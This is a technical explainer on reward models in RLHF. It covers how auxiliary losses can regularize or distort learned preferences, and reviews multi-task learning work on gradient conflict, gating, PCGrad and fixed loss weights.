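# Auxiliary losses in reward model training: when they regularize learned preferences and when they distort them

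## How a reward model is trained and what an extra loss changes

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the response. Developers use it in place of human judges, who cannot read every output that training produces. They fit the reward model to human judgments of a limited set of responses, then adjust the language model (called the *policy* in this setting) so that its responses score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

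Fitting the reward model means minimizing a loss, a number that grows as the scores disagree more with the judgments. Developers often add another loss, which may train the model to predict text, match numerical ratings, write critiques, or produce scores that carry no information about length. They usually hope the extra task will keep the model from learning accidental patterns in the data, but it may also pull the scores away from what people actually prefer. These two outcomes can be hard to tell apart because of properties of the main loss.

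### From comparisons to a score

Most of the raw material is pairwise comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks one, which gives a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

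A gap of zero means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 3 means 95%. The preference loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotators' actual choices:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks incorrectly by one point. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, which is 0.27 for the first pair and 0.73 for the second, so pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly affect training more.

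Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the default architecture. A pretrained language model serves as the backbone, its internal state at the last token serves as a summary of prompt and response, and one linear layer turns that summary into the score:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top \phi_\theta(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_\theta$ is the vector of features from the backbone, $\theta$ stands for the backbone's weights, and $w$ is the reward head. Other heads can read the same features and serve other losses. (There are also generative reward models, which produce their judgment as text. *RRC* (2026) compares the two kinds on the same preference data.)

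According to the textbook, an early verifier for grade-school mathematics learned to mark solutions right or wrong, with next-token prediction as an extra loss. This practice did not remain the default. Many popular works have since modified the Bradley-Terry loss, but no single variant has become the best practice.

### What the comparisons leave open

The preference loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding any amount $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to both scores leaves that difference unchanged, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), comparisons determine the scores, up to one common shift, only if they link all the items into a connected graph. Reward modeling doesn't meet this condition, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt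 and so never link responses to different prompts. The network still assigns some score level to every prompt because its weights are shared, but the comparisons don't determine that level.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, shows this effect in three preference datasets scored with one reward model. Chosen responses in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23, while rejected responses in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08. This doesn't mean the rejected Arena responses are better, because only the gaps between chosen and rejected responses within each dataset are meaningful. On average, the chosen responses scored 4 to 7 points higher than the rejected ones in each dataset.

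Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change which response ranks highest. The shift matters when several reward models are combined, since a median over five scores is meaningless if each model has its own zero. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$. This auxiliary loss can distort very little, because when a prompt has a single pair, a shift alone can bring the sum to zero without changing the gap between the two rewards.

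The overall scale of the scores is less free, because larger gaps between scores predict more decisive choices, and the labels can contradict that prediction. RLHF also usually penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all scores by a constant is equivalent to dividing that penalty by the same constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way and still train different policies, so even an extra loss that only shrinks the scores affects policy training.

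A more serious problem is that the comparisons may not determine which features the score depends on. Take a reward that is linear in two features, quality and detail, and suppose that in every compared pair the difference in quality equals the difference in detail. Then the weights (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 1.0) give the same difference in score on every pair, and so the same loss. But they can rank the responses differently in a new pair where one has more detail and the other has higher quality. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that two weight vectors predict the same choices exactly when their difference is orthogonal to every feature difference among the compared pairs.

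Artifacts are properties, such as length or bold type, that have nothing to do with the prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that if an artifact correlates perfectly with real quality in the data, training cannot establish whether the artifact influences the label at all. Weaker correlations also cause problems. If 80% of winning responses are longer, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. The label can't correct this because it records which response won but not which quality decided it, a limitation that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also stresses.

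Real data have a milder form of this problem. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier measurements in which the longer response was chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. They trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on one such dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The model's accuracy was 87.6% when the right answer was more elaborate, but 42.4%, worse than guessing, when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

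Some of these habits come from annotators, who may favor familiar formats or concise answers by default, without having thought about it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry scores can represent a systematic default of this kind perfectly, so a reward model that fits the labels perfectly also learns the default and can reverse the ranking that the same people would give on reflection.

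### Fidelity, robustness and overoptimization

*Fidelity* is how closely the learned scores match the preferences of the people the model should represent. It is usually measured by accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is an approximation because the labels may not fully reflect those preferences. *Robustness* is how well that match holds for new prompts, new responses and deliberate optimization against the score.

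High accuracy does not guarantee robustness. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models. On a summarization task, the largest models averaged 71.4% held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise reports that a generative reward model's in-distribution accuracy did not by itself predict how well it trained a policy.

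Picking the best of 16 is an example of *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It requires no further training, and a larger $n$ applies more optimization pressure. The standard measure of that pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the statistical distance between the selected responses and the policy's ordinary ones. Researchers use the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for it, which gives about 1.8 for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$.

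Turn the dial far enough and the responses get worse. This is *overoptimization*: the reward model's score keeps rising while quality by the true standard falls. Measuring it with human judges would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a *gold reward model*, a large model whose scores count as the truth by stipulation. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

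$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

which rises, peaks at $d = a/2b$ and then declines. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores.

Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, selecting on it would waste effort but never lower the gold score. Since the gold score did fall, either the noise is less well behaved or the errors are systematic, as a learned preference for length would be.

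The best achievable gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons, $M$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and found that this gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Their experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, over which $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases by only about 40%.

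Their accompanying theory puts an upper bound on the gain from $M$ comparisons, regardless of how the proxy is fitted to them. In that very stylized model, a penalty that only reprocesses the same comparisons may bring training closer to the bound but cannot raise it. The bound does not apply to ratings and critiques, because they add information beyond the comparisons.

### Two routes to the score

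With an auxiliary loss the training objective becomes

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{aux}}$$

where the auxiliary weight $\lambda$ sets how much the extra loss counts. Notation varies. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, write $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha L_{\text{reg}}$, which has the same minimum as $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so that their $\alpha = 0.2$ would be $\lambda = 0.25$ here.

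Their model illustrates the indirect route. The backbone feeds a reward head, which trains on the comparisons, and a language-model head, which trains on text generation. The text loss does not contain $w$ and so exerts no force on the reward head. What it moves is $\theta$, and the score changes because the features underneath it have changed. After a small gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ on the backbone, the auxiliary loss has shifted the gap between responses A and B by approximately

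$$-\,\varepsilon\lambda\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\,[\,r(x,A) - r(x,B)\,],\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{aux}} \big\rangle$$

If that inner product is zero, this step doesn't change the gap for the pair. If the developer freezes the backbone, the auxiliary loss doesn't change the gap for any pair, however large $\lambda$ is. Otherwise the gap moves, and the direction is hard to guess from a description of the task. Practice at predicting text, for example, could favor the terse answer or the long one. Researchers in multi-task learning study both gradient conflict, where the gradients of two losses oppose each other, and negative transfer, where the extra task worsens performance on the main task on held-out data.

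A penalty on the score itself, or on the reward head's input features, acts directly on the reward. The penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues is of this type, as are penalties on the correlation between score and length. A penalty on the score works even with a frozen backbone, because it can still change $w$. The effects of these penalties are much easier to predict because the designer chooses in advance what should change, though that choice may be wrong.

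### A worked example: quality and detail

Suppose training on comparisons alone has produced the reward

$$r = 1.0 \times \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{detail}$$

Response A has quality 0.4 and detail 1.0 and scores 0.9. It ranks just above Response B, which has quality 0.8 and no detail and scores 0.8.

Now the developer adds the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}w_d^2$ on the detail coefficient $w_d$, with weight $\lambda$. Near its minimum the preference loss looks like a parabola. Take its curvature to be 1 and hold the quality coefficient still, and the quantity to minimize is

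$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_d - 0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w_d^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w_d = 0.5/(1+\lambda)$. A's score is then $0.4 + 0.5/(1+\lambda)$, which drops below 0.8 once $\lambda$ passes 0.25.

| λ | Detail coefficient | Score of A | Score of B | Rise in preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.014 |
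| 1 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.031 |

Whether the flip is good or bad depends on what people prefer. If they value detail as much as the original coefficient implied, they prefer A, and the penalty has caused a *distortion*, meaning that the auxiliary loss has moved the learned preferences away from what people prefer. If detailed answers in the training data merely happened to be the better ones, the 0.5 was spurious and the penalty has corrected it. Every number in the table, including the preference loss in the last column, is the same in both cases. The preference loss rises in either case because the model now fits the labels slightly less well.

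The threshold of 0.25 also assumes that the quality coefficient stays fixed, which is right only if quality and detail vary independently across the compared pairs. When they tend to increase together, the quality coefficient grows as the detail coefficient shrinks, partly compensating for it. With a cross-term of 0.6 in the curvature, the ranking flips at a $\lambda$ of about 0.12, half the earlier value.

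Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an experiment on RM-Bench. To make their reward model rely less on style, they reweighted the training pairs rather than adding a penalty. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points where style had pointed to the wrong answer and fell by 14.0 where it had pointed to the right one, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. Relying on style was plainly an error there, because RM-Bench has correct answers. It may not be an error for open-ended requests, which have no answer key and where some readers do want the longer answer.

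Even a tester who knows the true reward cannot always tell from test scores whether suppressing a single feature has fixed a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that three outcomes can produce identical results on every score computed from a fixed test distribution: a genuine fix, a shift of the reliance onto some other feature, and an overcorrection that lowers true quality. In their construction, the difference appears only in the responses of a policy optimized against the corrected model.

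## What multi-task learning found about interference, weighting and negative transfer

When a preference loss and an auxiliary loss train the same backbone, each training step combines their gradients, and one gradient can cancel part of the other. Researchers in multi-task learning, the field that trains one network on several tasks at once, have studied this interference mostly in image classifiers, translation systems and simulated robots. Their early remedies modified the gradients at every step. Later experiments found that well-chosen fixed loss weights usually work about as well, and that conflict between gradients does not reliably predict whether the auxiliary task does harm.

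### Two gradients that conflict

Suppose the shared backbone has two parameters. At some step, the preference loss has gradient $g_p = (1, 0)$ and the auxiliary loss has gradient $g_a = (-1, 1)$. Gradient descent subtracts the learning rate times an update $u$ from the parameters. To first order, each loss then falls by the learning rate times the inner product of its gradient with $u$.

Here $g_p \cdot g_a = -1$, so a step that follows one loss alone makes the other worse. This is gradient conflict. Researchers usually report it as a cosine, which leaves out the lengths of the gradients:

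$$\cos(g_p, g_a) = \frac{-1}{1 \times \sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71$$

How much the conflict costs depends on how the optimizer combines the two gradients.

| Rule | Update $u$ | Progress on preference loss | Progress on auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss alone | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Plain sum, λ = 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Project both gradients | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
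| Project only the auxiliary gradient | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The plain sum makes no progress on the preference loss. With weight $\lambda$ on the auxiliary loss, the progress is $1-\lambda$, so a small weight slows it only slightly and any weight above 1 makes the preference loss rise.

The last two rows use projection, which removes from one gradient its component along the other. Projecting $g_a$ against $g_p$ gives

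$$g_a - \frac{g_a \cdot g_p}{\|g_p\|^2}\, g_p = (-1,1) + (1,0) = (0,1)$$

and adding this to $g_p$ leaves the progress on the preference loss at 1. Dey and Ning (2024), in *Enhancing Molecular Property Prediction with Auxiliary Learning and Task-Specific Adaptation*, write out this one-sided projection for networks that predict a single target property of a molecule with the help of auxiliary tasks. Projecting both gradients also turns $g_p$ into (0.5, 0.5), which halves the progress on the preference loss.

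The one-sided version seems not to slow progress on the preference loss partly because its update is longer. When that update is rescaled to length 1, it makes progress of 0.71 on the preference loss, compared with 1 for the preference gradient alone.

### Gating and gradient surgery

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, started from the situation that a reward model is in: only the main task counts, and the auxiliary task is worth having only if it helps. Their rule is a gate. If the cosine between the two gradients is zero or positive, the optimizer uses both. If it is negative, the optimizer uses the main gradient alone. (A weighted variant multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine when that is positive.)

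A one-parameter example shows why a fixed weight on the auxiliary loss might be wrong. Let the main loss be $(\theta-10)^2$ and the auxiliary loss $\theta^2$. At $\theta=-20$, both losses fall as $\theta$ grows, so the auxiliary loss speeds up training. At $\theta=5$, the main loss still falls as $\theta$ grows, but the auxiliary loss rises, so its gradient pushes $\theta$ back toward zero.

Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, gated training converges to a local minimum of the main loss. The proof doesn't cover how fast it converges, and they give examples in which the gate slows training.

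Their experiments show that the gate can stop an auxiliary task from lowering accuracy, but that noise can make it fail. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize one class of photograph, with a second class as the auxiliary task. Related pairs, such as trimaran and catamaran, had higher cosines than unrelated pairs, such as traffic light and rock python, which had mostly negative ones. Joint training on unrelated pairs lowered accuracy throughout. The gate eventually brought accuracy back to the single-task level, but only began to block the auxiliary task at around step 15,000.

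In another experiment the main task was to classify upright handwritten digits and the auxiliary task was to classify rotated ones. With a 45-degree rotation, main-task error was 2.15% with single-task training, 2.36% with joint training and 2.10% with the gate. At 135 degrees the errors were 2.11%, 2.50% and 2.37%, so the gate removed only a third of the error that joint training added. Standard deviations over ten runs were between 0.1 and 0.2 points for most of these results, so the gate's 0.05-point gain over single-task training at 45 degrees is well within the variation between runs.

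The gate helped most clearly in a test on 1,000 small gridworlds, where an agent learned partly by imitating a teacher. The teacher had trained on a version with extra rewards that were later removed, so imitating it helped in some places and hurt in others. After 10,000 steps, gated agents scored about 3 points, while agents that learned from their own rewards alone and agents that simply added the imitation loss both scored slightly above 1. But when the teacher was perfect, the gate did worse than simply adding the loss, because noisy gradient estimates made it block imitation that would have helped.

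Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, had a different aim, which was good average performance on every task. Their algorithm, PCGrad (for "projecting conflicting gradients"), keeps the part of each gradient that does not conflict:

1. Compute each task's gradient on the shared parameters.
2. For each task $i$, go through the other tasks $j$ in random order. Whenever the current $g_i$ has a negative inner product with the original $g_j$, replace it with $g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$.
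3. Add up the edited gradients and pass the sum to the ordinary optimizer.

Yu and colleagues think conflict between gradients is not harmful by itself, since the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for reducing the sum of the losses. They expect trouble when the conflicting gradients also differ greatly in length and the loss has high curvature, a combination they call the "tragic triad". The longer gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the step help the dominant task less and hurt the other more than the gradients alone would indicate.

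Their main theorem makes this precise for two losses and one step. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the summed gradient (a ceiling on how fast it can change), $\ell$ a lower bound on the curvature along the plain step, and $t$ the step size. PCGrad reaches a summed loss at least as low as the plain step does if

$$\text{(a)}\ \cos\phi \le -\Phi, \qquad \text{(b)}\ \ell \ge \xi L, \qquad \text{(c)}\ t \ge \frac{2}{\ell - \xi L}$$

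$$\Phi = \frac{2\|g_1\|\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2}, \qquad \xi = (1-\cos^2\phi)\,\frac{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}{\|g_1+g_2\|^2}$$

$\Phi$ equals 1 when the gradients have the same length and approaches 0 as one becomes much longer than the other. For the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1), $\Phi$ is 0.94 and the cosine is only −0.71, so condition (a) fails. Condition (b) also fails, because $\xi$ is 2.5 and $\ell$ can't exceed $L$. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad might still help here.

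Since $\ell \le L$, condition (c) also requires a step of at least $2/L$. Standard analysis does not guarantee that plain gradient descent lowers the loss with steps that long, so the theorem compares PCGrad with a plain step that is already too long. A separate convergence theorem for convex losses requires $t \le 1/L$, so no step size satisfies both theorems. Under the convergence theorem, PCGrad either reaches the minimum of the summed loss or stops where the two gradients are exactly opposite. Yu and colleagues consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because small training batches are noisy.

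Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on the image dataset CIFAR-100, which they split into 20 tasks. One shared network with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, while separate networks averaged 67.7%. On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 tasks in the larger one. Ordinary shared policies learned fewer than half of the tasks in each set. Separately trained policies eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger one.

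### The dispute over fixed weights

Gradient surgery is worth the extra computation only if it outperforms *scalarization*, which is training on a fixed weighted sum of losses. In 2022, two groups reran the comparison and found no advantage for gradient surgery, though each strengthened the fixed-sum baseline in a different way.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*) summed the task losses with every weight at 1 and added ordinary regularization, such as penalties on the model's parameters, dropout and early stopping. On three image benchmarks and Meta-World, neither PCGrad nor any of the other specialized optimizers they tested consistently beat this plain sum. PCGrad also took roughly 35 times as long per pass through a dataset with 40 facial attributes. On the 50-task version of Meta-World, a plain run took about 15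 hours and a PCGrad run more than a week. Kurin and colleagues believe plain training looked so weak in the original PCGrad experiments because those runs did not normalize rewards across tasks.

They also explain why surgery and weighting might end up in similar places. PCGrad, they prove, is equivalent to rescaling each task's gradient at every step by a factor that depends on the other gradients. The two-parameter example shows this directly:

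$$(0.5,\ 1.5) = 2\,g_p + 1.5\,g_a$$

This is the update of a weighted sum with λ = 0.75 and twice the learning rate. Projecting only the auxiliary gradient gives $2g_p + g_a$, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, also with twice the learning rate. The implied weight changes from step to step, so PCGrad is not equivalent to any one fixed weight over a whole run, but a weighted sum could produce the direction of each update.

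Kurin and colleagues found that, without any explicit regularization, models trained with the specialized optimizers overfitted later than models trained on the plain sum of the losses, much as they would with a weight penalty. They suggest this may be partly because several of these optimizers can stop before the summed loss reaches its minimum.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights instead. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, using about 41 million French and 26 million Chinese examples, and varied the share of French from 10% to 90%. The models trace out a *Pareto front*, a set of trade-offs in which neither language can improve unless the other gets worse. Every specialized optimizer produced a trade-off on this front that some fixed mix could also reach. In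 most runs, the task weights these optimizers set barely changed during training.

Romanian had only 610,000 examples. There was still a trade-off between Romanian and French on the training data, but on held-out text a fixed mix of about 30% Romanian and 70% French was best for both languages. The specialized optimizers settled on nearly equal weights and did significantly worse. A weight can thus matter more for its effect on overfitting than for how it balances the tasks.

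Researchers often try three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues also found that shifting the starting point of such a grid changed the best result 6 to 7 times as much, measured by standard deviation, as changing the random seed. Repeating a run with several seeds is therefore not enough to show that a new method helps, because the gain may come from a weak baseline. The same warning applies to reward-model papers that add a loss, tune it, and compare the result with an untuned Bradley-Terry baseline.

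### Conflict is a poor predictor of harm

If editing conflicting gradients rarely beats a good fixed weight, conflict may not be the main problem. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on DomainNet, a dataset of about 600,000 images in six styles, such as paintings, photographs and quick line drawings. One style served as the target task and the others as auxiliary tasks. From the same point midway through training, they took single joint steps with different task weights and recorded the cosine between the gradients and the change in accuracy on held-out target images.

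Gradient conflict and negative transfer were not strongly correlated, and some of the worst negative transfer occurred when the gradients agreed closely. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced the auxiliary task with a standard penalty on the squared weights. Such a penalty often conflicts with the main loss, and people use it because the conflict keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. However, the test measures the effect of only one step, and harm may build up over many.

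In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, negative transfer did track the mismatch between the training mix and the test data. For paintings, a small auxiliary weight λ brought the mix closer to the test images and raised accuracy, while a large one moved it further away and lowered accuracy. They call this weak negative transfer, because a better λ can prevent it. For line drawings, every positive λ hurt accuracy, which they call strong negative transfer.

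Their own method, ForkMerge, chooses the auxiliary task's weight based on performance on held-out target data. It trains one copy of the network on the target task alone and another on both tasks. After a set number of steps, it averages the two copies in whichever proportions score best on the held-out data, then repeats the cycle. If the auxiliary task only does harm, the jointly trained copy gets a share of zero.

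| Method on DomainNet | Average accuracy, six styles (%) | Accuracy on line drawings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target task alone | 69.8 | 73.0 |
| All tasks, equal weights | 63.0 | 50.8 |
| PCGrad | 63.3 | 50.4 |
| Gating by gradient similarity | 62.3 | 56.6 |
| All tasks first, then the target alone | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| ForkMerge | 71.1 | 73.0 |

Negative transfer was common here. With equal weights, 23 of the 30 possible pairs of styles hurt the target. PCGrad raised the equal-weights average by only 0.3 points, and gating lowered it by 0.7. Training on everything and then fine-tuning on the target did nearly as well as ForkMerge. Reward models are usually trained in a similar order, with the backbone learning to predict text before it is trained on comparisons, so a text loss during reward training has to add something that pretraining did not.

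The DomainNet comparison has no fixed weight tuned on held-out data, which is the baseline that the 2022 results show is needed. Jiang and colleagues did include one in a CIFAR-10 experiment with 4,000 labeled images and two auxiliary tasks. The error was 20.3% without the auxiliary tasks, 15.7% with equal weights, 15.0% with gating, 13.8% with weights from a grid search and 13.1% with ForkMerge. Most of the improvement over equal weights came from choosing the weights by their held-out results, and ForkMerge's more elaborate procedure lowered the error by another 0.7 percentage points.

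### Interference in language models

By 2026 researchers were running similar tests on large language models. Their experiments concern the training of policies, not of reward models.

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and open-ended chat together. The gradients of the two domains often conflicted, and the amount of conflict varied widely between parts of the network. Cai and colleagues therefore applied PCGrad separately to each module, such as the attention block of one layer, so that a conflict in one module would not alter the updates to the others.

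On the Llama model, the average benchmark score was 25.9 with plain mixing, 30.1 with PCGrad on the whole model and 30.2 with PCGrad on each module. On the Qwen model, the scores were 40.4, 44.2 and 44.9. PCGrad on the whole model was enough to get most of the gain. Applying it to each module made more difference when the training included a third domain, instruction following. Llama then scored 27.3, 30.3 and 32.6.

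These gains are larger than the 2022 papers would suggest, possibly because the main comparison is between surgery and an even mix of the two domains rather than a tuned one. However, Cai and colleagues did vary the mix on Qwen, and even with 90% mathematics the model did worse than one trained on mathematics alone. It is hard to tell from this how much of the advantage a thorough search over weights and learning rates would remove.

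A cosine computed over the whole model can miss such local conflicts. The inner product of two gradients is a sum over modules, so contributions of +0.5 from one module and −0.5 from another cancel. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found this pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained jointly on mathematics, code, question answering and creative writing. The whole-model cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed near zero, although the gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and consistently agreed in others.

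When they trained on the domains one after another, the mathematics score reached 66.49 after its own stage and fell to 57.66 after the question-answering and creative-writing stages. A short round of further mathematics training brought it back to 66.04, which suggests that the later stages had disturbed the skill without erasing it. The neurons that changed most in each domain's training overlapped by less than 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the neurons most active on mathematics and on question answering overlapped by 0.515. Training on one task can apparently disturb another by changing parameters that the other task uses but that its own training did not change much.

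In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, rewarding each response for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They tested nine existing ways of weighting the rewards or their gradients, and one of their own. They counted a run as interfering if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. A small Qwen2.5 model reached a final accuracy of 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone, but only 0.359 when trained on a plain weighted sum of all three rewards.

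The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Eighteen of the 19 interfering runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, the same procedure led to interference only with the plain weighted sum. Interference also appeared where the gradients did not strongly conflict, consistent with what Jiang and colleagues saw in images.

Lu and Jiang derive a different local test. To first order, an objective improves if its covariance with the combined score is positive, meaning that responses with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on that objective. The test explains some declines but not all. Because it describes only a single small step, it doesn't explain why accuracy on mathematics fell from its peak even though its covariance with the combined score was almost never negative. Their tenth method raises an objective's weight when its covariance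 is too low. In its strongest setting, it raised accuracy's share of the total weight to 74%, and final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, still well below the result of training on accuracy alone.

### What carries over to reward models

None of these experiments measured the angle between the gradients of a preference loss and an auxiliary loss in a language reward model, so they cannot show how often the two conflict in such models. Some of the reasoning still applies to these models, because it depends on the form of the losses and on what people use the model for.

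The most important difference is that a reward model has only one task that matters. Multi-task benchmarks reward a good balance across tasks, so PCGrad protects every task from every other. A developer who adds a text-prediction loss to a reward model usually has no use for the text predictions and gains nothing from a fair compromise on the Pareto front. In the two-parameter example, PCGrad gave up half the progress on the preference loss to help the auxiliary task. The setup of Du and colleagues fits reward modeling better because it weights the auxiliary loss according to its effect on the main task, and the best weight may be zero. Lu and Jiang's results also show that a weight that works on one backbone may fail on another. Even people who use a text-generation loss disagree about the right weight for it.

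Protecting the preference loss at every step is also the wrong goal, because it treats the labels as if they never need correcting. In the earlier example of quality and detail, the preference loss alone gave detail a coefficient of 0.5, and a penalty pulled that coefficient toward zero. Between 0 and 0.5 the two gradients have opposite signs, so a gate would switch the penalty off and the coefficient would settle at 0.5. If the 0.5 was spurious, the gate has removed the correction the developer wanted. The convergence guarantee that makes gating attractive is a drawback here, because it leads to the minimum of the preference loss, where the coefficient is 0.5.

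The absence of gradient conflict doesn't show that an auxiliary loss is safe, either. When quality and detail always differ by equal amounts in the compared pairs, the comparisons cannot separate the coefficients (1.5, 0) from (0.5, 1.0). The direction from the first to the second is (−1, 1), which is perpendicular to every preference gradient. An auxiliary loss could move the model all the way between them with a gradient cosine of exactly zero and no rise in the preference loss, yet reverse the ranking of some new responses. Projecting the auxiliary gradient wouldn't prevent this, because projection removes only the component along the preference gradient. Gradient logs can show that two losses interfere, but not whether the auxiliary loss is correcting the learned preferences or distorting them.

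The influence of an auxiliary loss can also change during training even when λ is fixed. The preference gradient for each pair carries the factor $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, which is 0.5 when the model scores the two responses equally and about 0.05 once it scores the preferred response three points higher. If the auxiliary gradient stays the same size while the preference gradient shrinks this much, the auxiliary loss has about ten times as much relative influence late in training as at the start. This ratio comes from the formula and may not hold in every run, since the auxiliary gradient may shrink too and misranked pairs keep their large gradients. It is still a reason to be suspicious of a λ chosen by comparing the two losses at the first step.

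The preference gradient has another factor that an auxiliary loss might change. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out how strongly each comparison updates a reward model. For the linear reward head, the size of the gradient from one pair is exactly

$$\big(1-\sigma(\text{gap})\big)\ \big\|\phi_\theta(x,y^+) - \phi_\theta(x,y^-)\big\|$$

The first factor measures how wrong the model is. The second is the distance between the backbone's representations of the two responses, which doesn't depend on whether the model ranks them correctly. For the backbone, the product of these factors gives only an upper bound, and only under a smoothness assumption.

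The distance between a pair's representations can affect the gradient more than the ranking error does. Suppose the model ranks one pair incorrectly by a point, and the two representations are 0.2 apart. The gradient on the head has size 0.73 × 0.2, or about 0.15. If the model ranks another pair correctly by a point, and the representations are 2 apart, the gradient has size 0.27 × 2, or 0.54. The correctly ranked pair therefore moves the head more than three times as far.

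Xie and colleagues found the same effect in practice. Among pairs with nearly equal errors, gradients grew steadily with distance. On the RewardBench benchmark, reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the weakest gradients, because the model represents a correct solution and one with a single wrong step similarly. Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the pair's distance relative to a running average over recent batches. It improved reasoning results by more than 5% in some settings, in tests with backbones of 2 and 3 billion parameters.

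An auxiliary loss that reshapes the representations would change these distances, and so might change how much each comparison counts. This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result. For instance, a text-prediction loss requires the model to distinguish responses that differ by one token, so it might push near-identical pairs apart and give them more weight. A penalty that removes information about length might pull together pairs that differ mainly in length and reduce their influence on the head. Only relative distances matter, since stretching all of them equally acts like a higher learning rate on the head. The effect could occur even if the gradients do not conflict, because the auxiliary loss would alter the preference gradients of later steps. Comparing the distances between paired responses in models trained with and without the auxiliary loss would show whether it occurs.

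## Llama 2's safety label and margin term

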